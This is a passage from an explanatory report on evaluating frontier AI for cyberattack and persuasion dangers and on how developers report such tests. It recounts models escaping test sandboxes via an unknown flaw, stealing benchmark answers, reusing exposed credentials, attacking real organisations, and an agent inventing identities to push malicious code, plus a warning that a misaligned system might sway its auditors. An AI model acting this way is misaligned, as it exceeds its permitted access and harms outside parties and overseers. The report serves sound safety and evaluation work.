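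Astra scored 39.0% on OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorised answers may explain some of the drop from its perfect score on the original ExploitBench, though the newer flaws may also have been harder. Since 39% of the 20 flaws is 7.8, the score is presumably an average over several tries. Astra could have had a fair chance at every flaw, or it could have exploited about eight reliably and the rest never. The first possibility would be much more alarming for anyone defending a browser.

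The expert-led work came closer to the definition. Besides the attack on a browser, OpenAI reported that Astra had combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. This is strong evidence that Astra can find and use unknown flaws in hardened software. It is less clear that a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems, and OpenAI hasn't published how many systems would.

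Zero Energy provides better evidence on the second condition. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

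The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models can compromise a more secure network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so it is clearly reliable enough to be useful to an attacker. Its true success rate could still be below 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty.

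The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the range had automatic defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show whether the model could avoid detection. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so although they had no passwords, they effectively started as an attacker already inside the network. The institute plans to test the two stages separately in the next version of the test. It still describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that succeeds every time may be able to do harder things.

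OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in its system card of 17 November, and the institute said its results supported the rating for Astra. Both models succeeded on the range, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High, failed. Three models are too few to show that the range reliably separates the two levels, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or better prompts.

No other company's model has a published Zero Energy score yet, so the results don't show how Claude Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4 would compare. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They compared it with other models on ExploitBench and published the uncertainty around each score. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which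 had come out less than seven months earlier.

Attackers may not need a Critical model to cause harm. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September 2026, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of them exploited new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency attributed the rise mainly to the combination of widely available hacking software and cheap models. Tests of whether a model can invent a new attack will miss the harm from carrying out old attacks faster and more often.

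### Break-ins during testing

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in software meant to restrict them, escaped, and took the test's answers from Hugging Face's database. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services.

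OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger containment, monitoring and access controls during tests, and accepted that these would slow its research. It later said that its production safeguards, which it had turned off to measure the models' full ability, would have prevented the break-in. The incident also raises a question about the High rating, since GPT-5.6 Sol took part in an attack that used previously unknown flaws in real systems. OpenAI did not separate GPT-5.6 Sol's contribution from the prototype's.

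Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that models had got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identified the partner as Irregular. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

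In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had disregarded good evidence that they were not in a simulation and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic still thought proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It tightened its test environments and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards.

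Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta blamed a configuration error at Irregular and said it was investigating, in a statement carried by Cybersecurity Docket's *Meta*. Google confirmed a similar case on 18 September, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. The confirmation followed a report in The Wall Street Journal. Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test by Irregular. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, the test was apparently misconfigured and the models reportedly took no information.

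Three rival developers had relied on the same contractor and suffered the same kind of failure. An external evaluator that works for several companies can make their results easier to compare, but a single mistake by the evaluator can also affect all of those results.

The AI Security Institute also had an incident, although it had given the models internet access on purpose. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test. The institute's *Incident Report* describes agents acting against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, and the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

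The AI Security Institute stopped its riskiest cyber tests while it limited internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

These accidents are unusually direct evidence that test results carry over to the real world. In most of the companies' cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. A real organisation with careless security may therefore be an easier target than a well-built range.

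Testers can avoid the danger by simulating everything, including the victims, but then they can't be sure the model would behave the same way with real victims. In OpenAI's simulated version of the ExploitGym test, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in different simulations, Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models also took harmful actions, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

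## How is the power to persuade measured, and who reports it?

A persuasion test needs human volunteers, whereas software can check whether a model has broken into a computer. The testers also have to decide what to compare the model with and how long a change of mind must last before it counts.

### Persuasion, manipulation and influence campaigns

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, which works by bypassing a person's ability to reason. A chatbot that gives a voter accurate figures on what a housing policy would cost is persuading without manipulating. It is manipulating if it invents a deadline or tries to make the voter feel guilty for hesitating, even if the voter ignores it.

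Besides persuading people, someone running an influence campaign has to create believable accounts, write posts in bulk, get people to see them and stop the platform from closing the accounts. A model that persuades no better than an average person could still be valuable to a campaign if it did the work of fifty employees. Persuasion experiments can't measure this, because the researchers supply the readers and pay them to keep reading. Testers could instead have an AI agent run a campaign on a simulated social network and compare its output and cost with those of human staff.

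Some tests measure only whether a model will agree to try to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus nearly always attempted persuasion on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and did so less often on plainly harmful ones. When FAR.AI returned to the subject, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. These results help judge a model's refusals, but they don't show whether anyone would have believed the model.

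### What to compare the model with

In biology, testers can measure a model's uplift by comparing novices who use it with novices who have only a search engine. Persuasion has no such obvious comparison, because someone who wants to change voters' minds might otherwise print a leaflet, hire canvassers or do nothing.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The team included researchers from Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, and tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

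| Comparison | AI's extra effect on agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| A neutral chat about something else | About 13 |
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |

The AI is equally persuasive in every row, but its developer could make it look almost three times as persuasive by publishing only the first figure rather than only the last.

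Which row matters most depends on who might misuse the model. A small gang of fraudsters can't hire world-champion debaters, so the comparison with ordinary people is more relevant to them. A government can hire professionals, but at the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid the canvassers, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33. A model that only matched the canvassers could therefore still provide a great deal of uplift by making it affordable to talk to a million people instead of a thousand.

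### Why the models won

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over the debaters. This matters for elicitation because a developer that tested its model with short, slow messages would conclude that it was no more persuasive than a skilled person.

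This is probably because a faster writer can make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims predicted the effect on opinion very closely, and more closely than the number of *accurate* claims did. This is a correlation across only 13 conditions, so it doesn't prove that the extra claims changed people's opinions. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up, which suggests that false claims can work about as well as true ones.

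An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also found that information was important to persuasion. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, facts mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the individual. However, the evidence on tailoring conflicts, as another study they cite found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

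### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the effect measured straight after a conversation is therefore temporary, although a single chat with the AI still had a detectable effect months later.

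The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Akbulut and colleagues review experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland which found that chatbots could persuade voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The experiments measured stated preferences rather than votes, and those preferences may change again before polling day. A real campaign would also have to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. If 100,000 people did, and the chatbot changed one vote in every 100, it would change 1,000 votes. A leaflet that reached 10 million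 people and changed one vote in 5,000 would change 2,000. A developer can measure how persuasive its model is in conversation, but the effect on an election may depend more on how many people the campaign can reach.

### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory.

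Google DeepMind measures *efficacy*, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour, and *propensity*, which is how often the model uses manipulative techniques. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), researchers recruited 610 people in Britain. Some talked to a model instructed to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. The researchers recorded each person's opinion before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

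Akbulut and colleagues describe a larger version with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Besides public policy, it covered investments and health supplements. Participants could, for example, put part of a bonus into a fund that the model had recommended. The funds, supplements and charities were all invented, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

In this version, the researchers either told the model to use manipulative techniques or gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model told not to deceive.

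The extra manipulation made little difference. On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the flashcards, with no significant difference between them. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions that people already held. On health, the version told not to deceive was worse than the flashcards at strengthening existing opinions. Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not measurably more effective. Counting techniques is therefore a poor way to predict how many people a model will sway, though it shows how often the model treats people badly.

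Indian participants also responded differently from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on 610 Britons is weak evidence about a model used worldwide.

### What an odds ratio of 3.6 means

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's highest odds ratio for changing beliefs was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, so this figure does not mean that belief change was 3.6 times as likely.

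The *odds* of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the flashcard group change their minds, the odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9 for the people who talked to the model. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a percentage, so about 47% of the people who talked to the model (0.9 ÷ 1.9) change their minds.

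| Flashcard group | Group that talked to the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 11 points |
| 20% | 47% | 27 points |
| 50% | 78% | 28 points |

The same odds ratio can therefore mean that the model changed the minds of either one extra person in nine or more than one extra person in four. Readers need the flashcard group's percentage to tell which, and the model card doesn't provide it.

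They also need the margin of error. Suppose 95 people in the flashcard group and 210 in the model's group initially opposed the position, which would be about half of each group in the Gemini 3 Pro study. If 20% of those opponents in the flashcard group and 47% in the model's group changed sides, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 6.4. Google also chose the highest of several results, and the highest result tends to be partly due to luck.

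Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached its *alert threshold*, a warning level below the main one. The card doesn't give a number for the alert threshold either, so outsiders can't tell whether 3.6 was close to it. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz complained that Google had run its safety tests but published only a quick summary that amounted to "nothing to see here".

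A chatbot can also answer questions and may hold people's attention for longer than flashcards do, whether or not it manipulates them. Google's efficacy measure counts everyone who changed their mind, including those persuaded by a good argument. To isolate the effect of manipulation, the researchers would need to compare the model with one that conversed just as much but argued honestly. The larger study came close to doing this on public policy and found no significant difference.

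### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each danger from low to critical. It dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be immediate or irreversible.

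OpenAI also said that its rules already prohibit people from using its products to manipulate political views, and that it builds in safeguards to support those rules. This is a weak reason to stop measuring persuasion. OpenAI also prohibits people from using its models to make biological weapons, but it still tests whether the models could help someone do it. And a rule about politics doesn't cover a fraudster who uses a chatbot to win a lonely person's trust.

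The five criteria are a better defence, because it's hard to show that a persuasive chatbot would do harm on the scale OpenAI counts as severe. Later evidence that most of the effect fades also gives OpenAI some support.

Mowshowitz objected at the time, writing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he was "definitely not okay" with the change. He had considered persuasion one of the best features of the first version because other companies' frameworks lacked it, and he noted that OpenAI had not even kept it as a research category. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

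### Who reports on persuasion

Of seven leading American developers, only Google DeepMind sets a threshold for manipulation in its main safety framework. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current main frameworks have none, although OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation. Amazon's, Meta's, Microsoft's and xAI's frameworks had none in December 2025. In China, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) included persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk.

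A company without a threshold may still run tests. Akbulut and colleagues note that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all mentioned manipulation or a related topic in public documents about their models. But these companies' safety frameworks don't commit them to repeating a test on the next model or to publishing a bad result. Outside researchers can do some of this testing and reporting, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, but their results may come long after a model's release.

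Google's own reporting has become longer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about fifteen pages to manipulation, including tests by outside organisations. Its chapter on how well safeguards prevent misuse has sections on cyberattack and on weapons but none on manipulation.

### Does persuasion belong with the severe risks?

The harm from persuasion usually consists of many small changes in what people think, which are hard to trace to a model and may soon fade, whereas a biological weapon or cyberattack can do enormous damage in a single event. Persuasion also has good uses, and a model that persuades people to take their medicine or leave a violent partner needs some of the same skill as one that persuades them to join a cult. If developers had to withhold every model that changed minds easily, the models that explained things best might be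 among them.

Averages are a poor guide to rare but terrible outcomes. If an extremist group's chatbot talked to a million people and one in 100,000 turned to violence, there would be ten attackers. An experiment with 7,000 participants would probably find none, and no ethics board would approve it. Google's outside testers approached the problem by sending Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy. They found few overtly harmful replies, but the test measured what the model wrote, not its effect on readers.

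A model might also cause severe harm by persuading a few people in important positions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could try to influence the people who audit it. Its influence would only have to last until someone approved the system.

The evidence so far justifies regularly testing how persuasive models are and publishing the results, which a developer can do without setting a threshold. It doesn't justify treating persuasion on ordinary political questions the same way as help with a biological weapon. An online study of 610 people is much easier to run than eight weeks of laboratory work. Developers could also safely test the danger to auditors by having a model try to persuade trained reviewers to approve a fictional release they should reject.

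## What must a report contain for an outsider to judge it?

Google's odds ratio of 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost useless to readers without the comparison group's result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that developers should publish to prevent such gaps. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover question-based tests and similar automated tasks on chemical and biological weapons. No single test has to meet all 28, because some apply only to tests marked by people and others only to tests marked automatically.

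### The details that STREAM requires

Under STREAM, a developer explains who might misuse the model, what kind of weapon they might want and which of the model's abilities would help them. It gives the scores that would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks these abilities, and states whether it chose those scores before running the test. The developer also publishes at least one sample question with an answer, with dangerous words blacked out if necessary, and explains whether the sample is typical.

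Readers also need to know how many questions there were, who wrote the answer key and who marked the answers. If an AI model did the marking, the developer should report how often its marks matched those of human experts, because AI markers sometimes give models from their own family higher marks than they deserve.

Other criteria cover elicitation. The developer should list the prompts, tools, number of attempts, compute limits and any active safeguards, and identify the version it tested. If it released a different version, it should estimate how much the two differ in ability, because the difference can be large, as it was between the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

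STREAM requires a suitable summary of the scores, such as the average or the best result, with a margin of error. The best result can matter more than the average, because an attacker may need only one correct set of instructions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by members of the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, gives an example of why the margin matters. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87% is not clearly better.

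A score also needs a comparison, preferably with human experts. The developer should report the number of experts, their qualifications, how it recruited them, how long they had and what they were paid or offered for doing well. Bored or rushed experts score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviews 115 such comparisons and argues that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough. Developers can compare a model with earlier models instead, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can hide a gradual rise to a dangerous level.

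The last group of items connects the results to the decision. The developer states its conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and whether it told anyone this in advance. It predicts how much users might improve the model's performance over the next few months. It also reports how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether any of them disagreed.

A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The score measures the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a bad test, although readers should then be able to see that the test was bad. Adding up the points would also be misleading, because a report earns as much for giving the number of test questions as for explaining what result would have changed the decision, which is much harder.

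STREAM's main limitation is that it doesn't fully cover expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, which now heavily influence decisions about biology. For trials, it offers preliminary advice, such as explaining how the researchers chose the task, and suggests borrowing from the rules for reporting medical trials. McCaslin and colleagues thought the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other dangers, including cyberattack, but they do not appear to have published an extension or a second version. A cyber version would have to require reports to state the token budget, the number of tries and whether anyone was defending the network.

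Other organisations have filled some of the gaps. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES) published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its guidance covers automated tests on any subject, but not trials with people, tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results. There is no agreed method for judging safeguards, but GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations for doing so.

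### A poor entry and a good one

Suppose a developer tests a new model's knowledge of virology. It could publish this:

> We tested the model for dangerous biological knowledge. The model is below our threshold.

Or it could reach the same conclusion like this:

> We are concerned that a biology graduate with no virology training could use the model to produce a known virus. Failed experiments would be one of their main obstacles, so we asked the model 120 short questions about why laboratory work fails. One of the easier questions was "A gel shows no bands, even for the reference sample. What should you check first?" A good answer is to check whether the stain worked. Two outside virologists wrote the answer key and a third checked it. An AI model marked the answers, and agreed with a virologist on 94 of the 100 we checked. We tested a helpful-only version of the model we are releasing.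 It could search the web and use 200,000 tokens per question, and we spent 60 hours improving its prompts. It averaged 24% over five runs (95% confidence interval: 16% to 32%), and 19% without web search. Fifteen virologists, with web search and 20 minutes per question, averaged 45% (38% to 52%). Before testing, we told a government institute that we would treat a score below 30% as strong evidence that the model lacked this ability, and would run a laboratory trial if it scored higher. We conclude that the model is below our threshold, and will release it without a biology filter. Our six reviewers had nine days to consider the results, and one of them wanted to run the trial anyway. We expect our next model, due in four months, to score above 30%.

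Only the longer entry answers these questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who is the developer worried about? | Biology graduates without virology training |
| Did refusals lower the score? | Probably not, because the developer used a helpful-only version |
| Is 24% a high score? | It is about half the experts' average |
| Did the developer move the pass mark after seeing the result? | No, a government institute already had it |
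| What would have changed the decision? | A score of 30% or more would have led to a trial |
| Did anyone object? | Yes, one reviewer of six |

Critics can also use the evidence in the longer entry to challenge it. The confidence interval extends to 32%, so the model's true score could be above the 30% mark. Web search alone added five points, and better tools might add more. A reader could reasonably agree with the reviewer who wanted a trial. The short entry contains no evidence, so critics can't challenge it in the same way.

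### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three partly because the reports were among the most detailed available. All three predate STREAM, so the results describe ordinary practice rather than a failure to follow the standard.

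The number of criteria varies because some didn't apply to every test. The VCT is the Virology Capabilities Test.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met, per test | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on ProtocolQA; 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions | Expert scores on the VCT; a clear account of how OpenAI had changed ProtocolQA | Confidence intervals for the VCT; the effect of using an easier version of it |
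| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 | Expert scores on the VCT; a warning score for each test | Confidence intervals for the VCT; a sample from a private test on bioweapons |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 | Confidence intervals for the VCT | Expert scores |

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the VCT.

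OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the VCT, which suggested no progress. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which helped create the test, recommends a version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio later ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that an improvement might fail to show up in that format.

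Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, so the score was hard to interpret.

Of the 23 criteria in Reed and colleagues' summary, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. Developers could therefore have improved their reports considerably by copying one another, often by adding a few figures from a test's original paper. No report met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a specific statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic came closest to the last of these by giving warning scores, but it didn't explain how many tests a model would have to pass before the company changed its assessment.

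Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score the reports differently. They sent their assessments to the three companies for comment before publishing.

### Reporting in 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and some 2026 reports support this. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 gives warning scores and testing conditions for several tests, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers manipulation at length.

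But old gaps remain, including the figures missing from Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic hadn't explained what would have triggered its higher biological threshold. Reed and colleagues had found the same omission in all three reports a year earlier.

In the broadest evidence from 2026, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had published results, so readers usually had no second result to check a score against.

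Most of these tests measure ordinary abilities, such as mathematics, and developers may take more care over dangerous ones. Reuel and colleagues also relied on community databases, which may lack details found in developers' own documents. Nobody appears to have scored the main 2026 system cards against STREAM. These are probably better on average than the 2025 cards, but it isn't clear by how much.

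### What should stay private

A fuller report can be more dangerous. Besides posing an information hazard, publication can pose an *attention hazard* by giving people the idea for an attack they might not otherwise have considered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects discussions among the Forum's member AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure.

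| Audience | What developers would share |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, a sample question, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as governments, selected researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of possible attacks, detailed methods and interpretation, and elicitation techniques |
| The developer and those directly responsible for safety, sometimes including governments | Specific ways to exploit a model, training data and private test questions |

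Parts of this conflict with STREAM, which requires developers to publish their elicitation methods and connect each result to the decision. The Forum notes that many experts also wanted elicitation details to be public, but there wasn't enough agreement, so it suggests publishing the number of hours spent on elicitation as a compromise. It also thinks detailed methods for trials with human participants should usually stay private or within trusted networks. That seems too cautious as a general rule. Hong and colleagues published a great deal about the design of their trial, which used a harmless virus.

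How much a developer should publish can also depend on the result. Some experts consulted by the Forum argue that a developer should publish more than usual when it claims that its model lacks an ability. This makes sense because details of a test the model failed give an attacker little help, and readers need them to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish only the overall level of risk.

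Developers have other reasons for secrecy. Elicitation techniques and training data can be commercially valuable. Later models may memorise published test questions, so the AAIMES Network recommends keeping a large share of each test private.

### Telling caution from weak evidence

All of these reasons are legitimate, but a developer can also use them to hide poor work. A developer that spent 200 hours working on prompts and one that spent two could both write that they withheld their elicitation methods for security reasons, and a reader couldn't tell from that statement which had done more work.

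But many of the details that developers leave out are harmless. The number of questions in a test, the width of a confidence interval and the number of experts who took part would not help anyone make a weapon, and few of these figures would help a competitor. If a developer cites security but omits these figures too, readers should suspect that the evidence is weak.

When details really are dangerous, STREAM allows a developer to show them to an independent organisation and publish that organisation's statement about them. The statement needs to be specific (for example, "we repeated 20 of the questions and got similar scores"), because a general one such as "we reviewed the developer's methods" would tell readers very little. The organisation also needs enough access to form its own view, and it should disclose any payment or other tie to the developer.

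Developers can also mark and explain each omission, as Anthropic has promised to do in its Risk Reports. The Forum suggests that details of a model's vulnerabilities could be shared more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. A developer that commits to a date for sharing its evidence will eventually have to let others examine it.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

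The details that outsiders most need about a newly discovered weakness in encryption are also the most dangerous to publish. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical and said, in effect, that they were not an immediate threat. They added that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

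OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the algorithms involved in their cryptography discoveries, explain their research methods, or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that neither the companies nor the government had made clear whether the discoveries only weaken the affected cryptographic methods or break them completely.

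Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running its code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only makes an attack faster. A computer can verify a proof of the speed-up, but experts still have to confirm that the proof is about the right claim.

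The companies had a strong case for saying less in December. Naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look, and organisations can't replace their cryptography quickly. Even though they are hurrying, Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards until the first half of 2027.

Saying so little also had a drawback. Johnson described an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the companies spoke.

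Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This confirmation is close to the independent statement that STREAM recommends. It gives the public good reason to believe that the weaknesses exist, but not enough information to judge how serious they are.

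The companies could probably have disclosed more without helping attackers. They did not explain how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did, which matters greatly for judging the models' abilities. They also did not say whether the discoveries crossed a threshold in either company's safety framework. They wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses, but withheld the dates that would let anyone check this. They gave no date for publishing the rest, although they could have tied publication to progress in replacing the affected methods.

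Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the academic cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026) accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but argues that such restrictions could be disastrous for public research. If academics can't use the best models to look for weaknesses, fewer people outside the companies and governments will be able to rediscover these findings and judge how serious they are.

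## What do developers report about safeguards and about misuse after release?

Grubbs's objection to restrictions on cryptography applies to safeguards in general, because a filter strict enough to stop attackers will usually stop some honest researchers too. Readers need figures for how often safeguards stop each group. They also need to know who tried to misuse the model after release and how many of them the developer caught.

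### Four layers of protection

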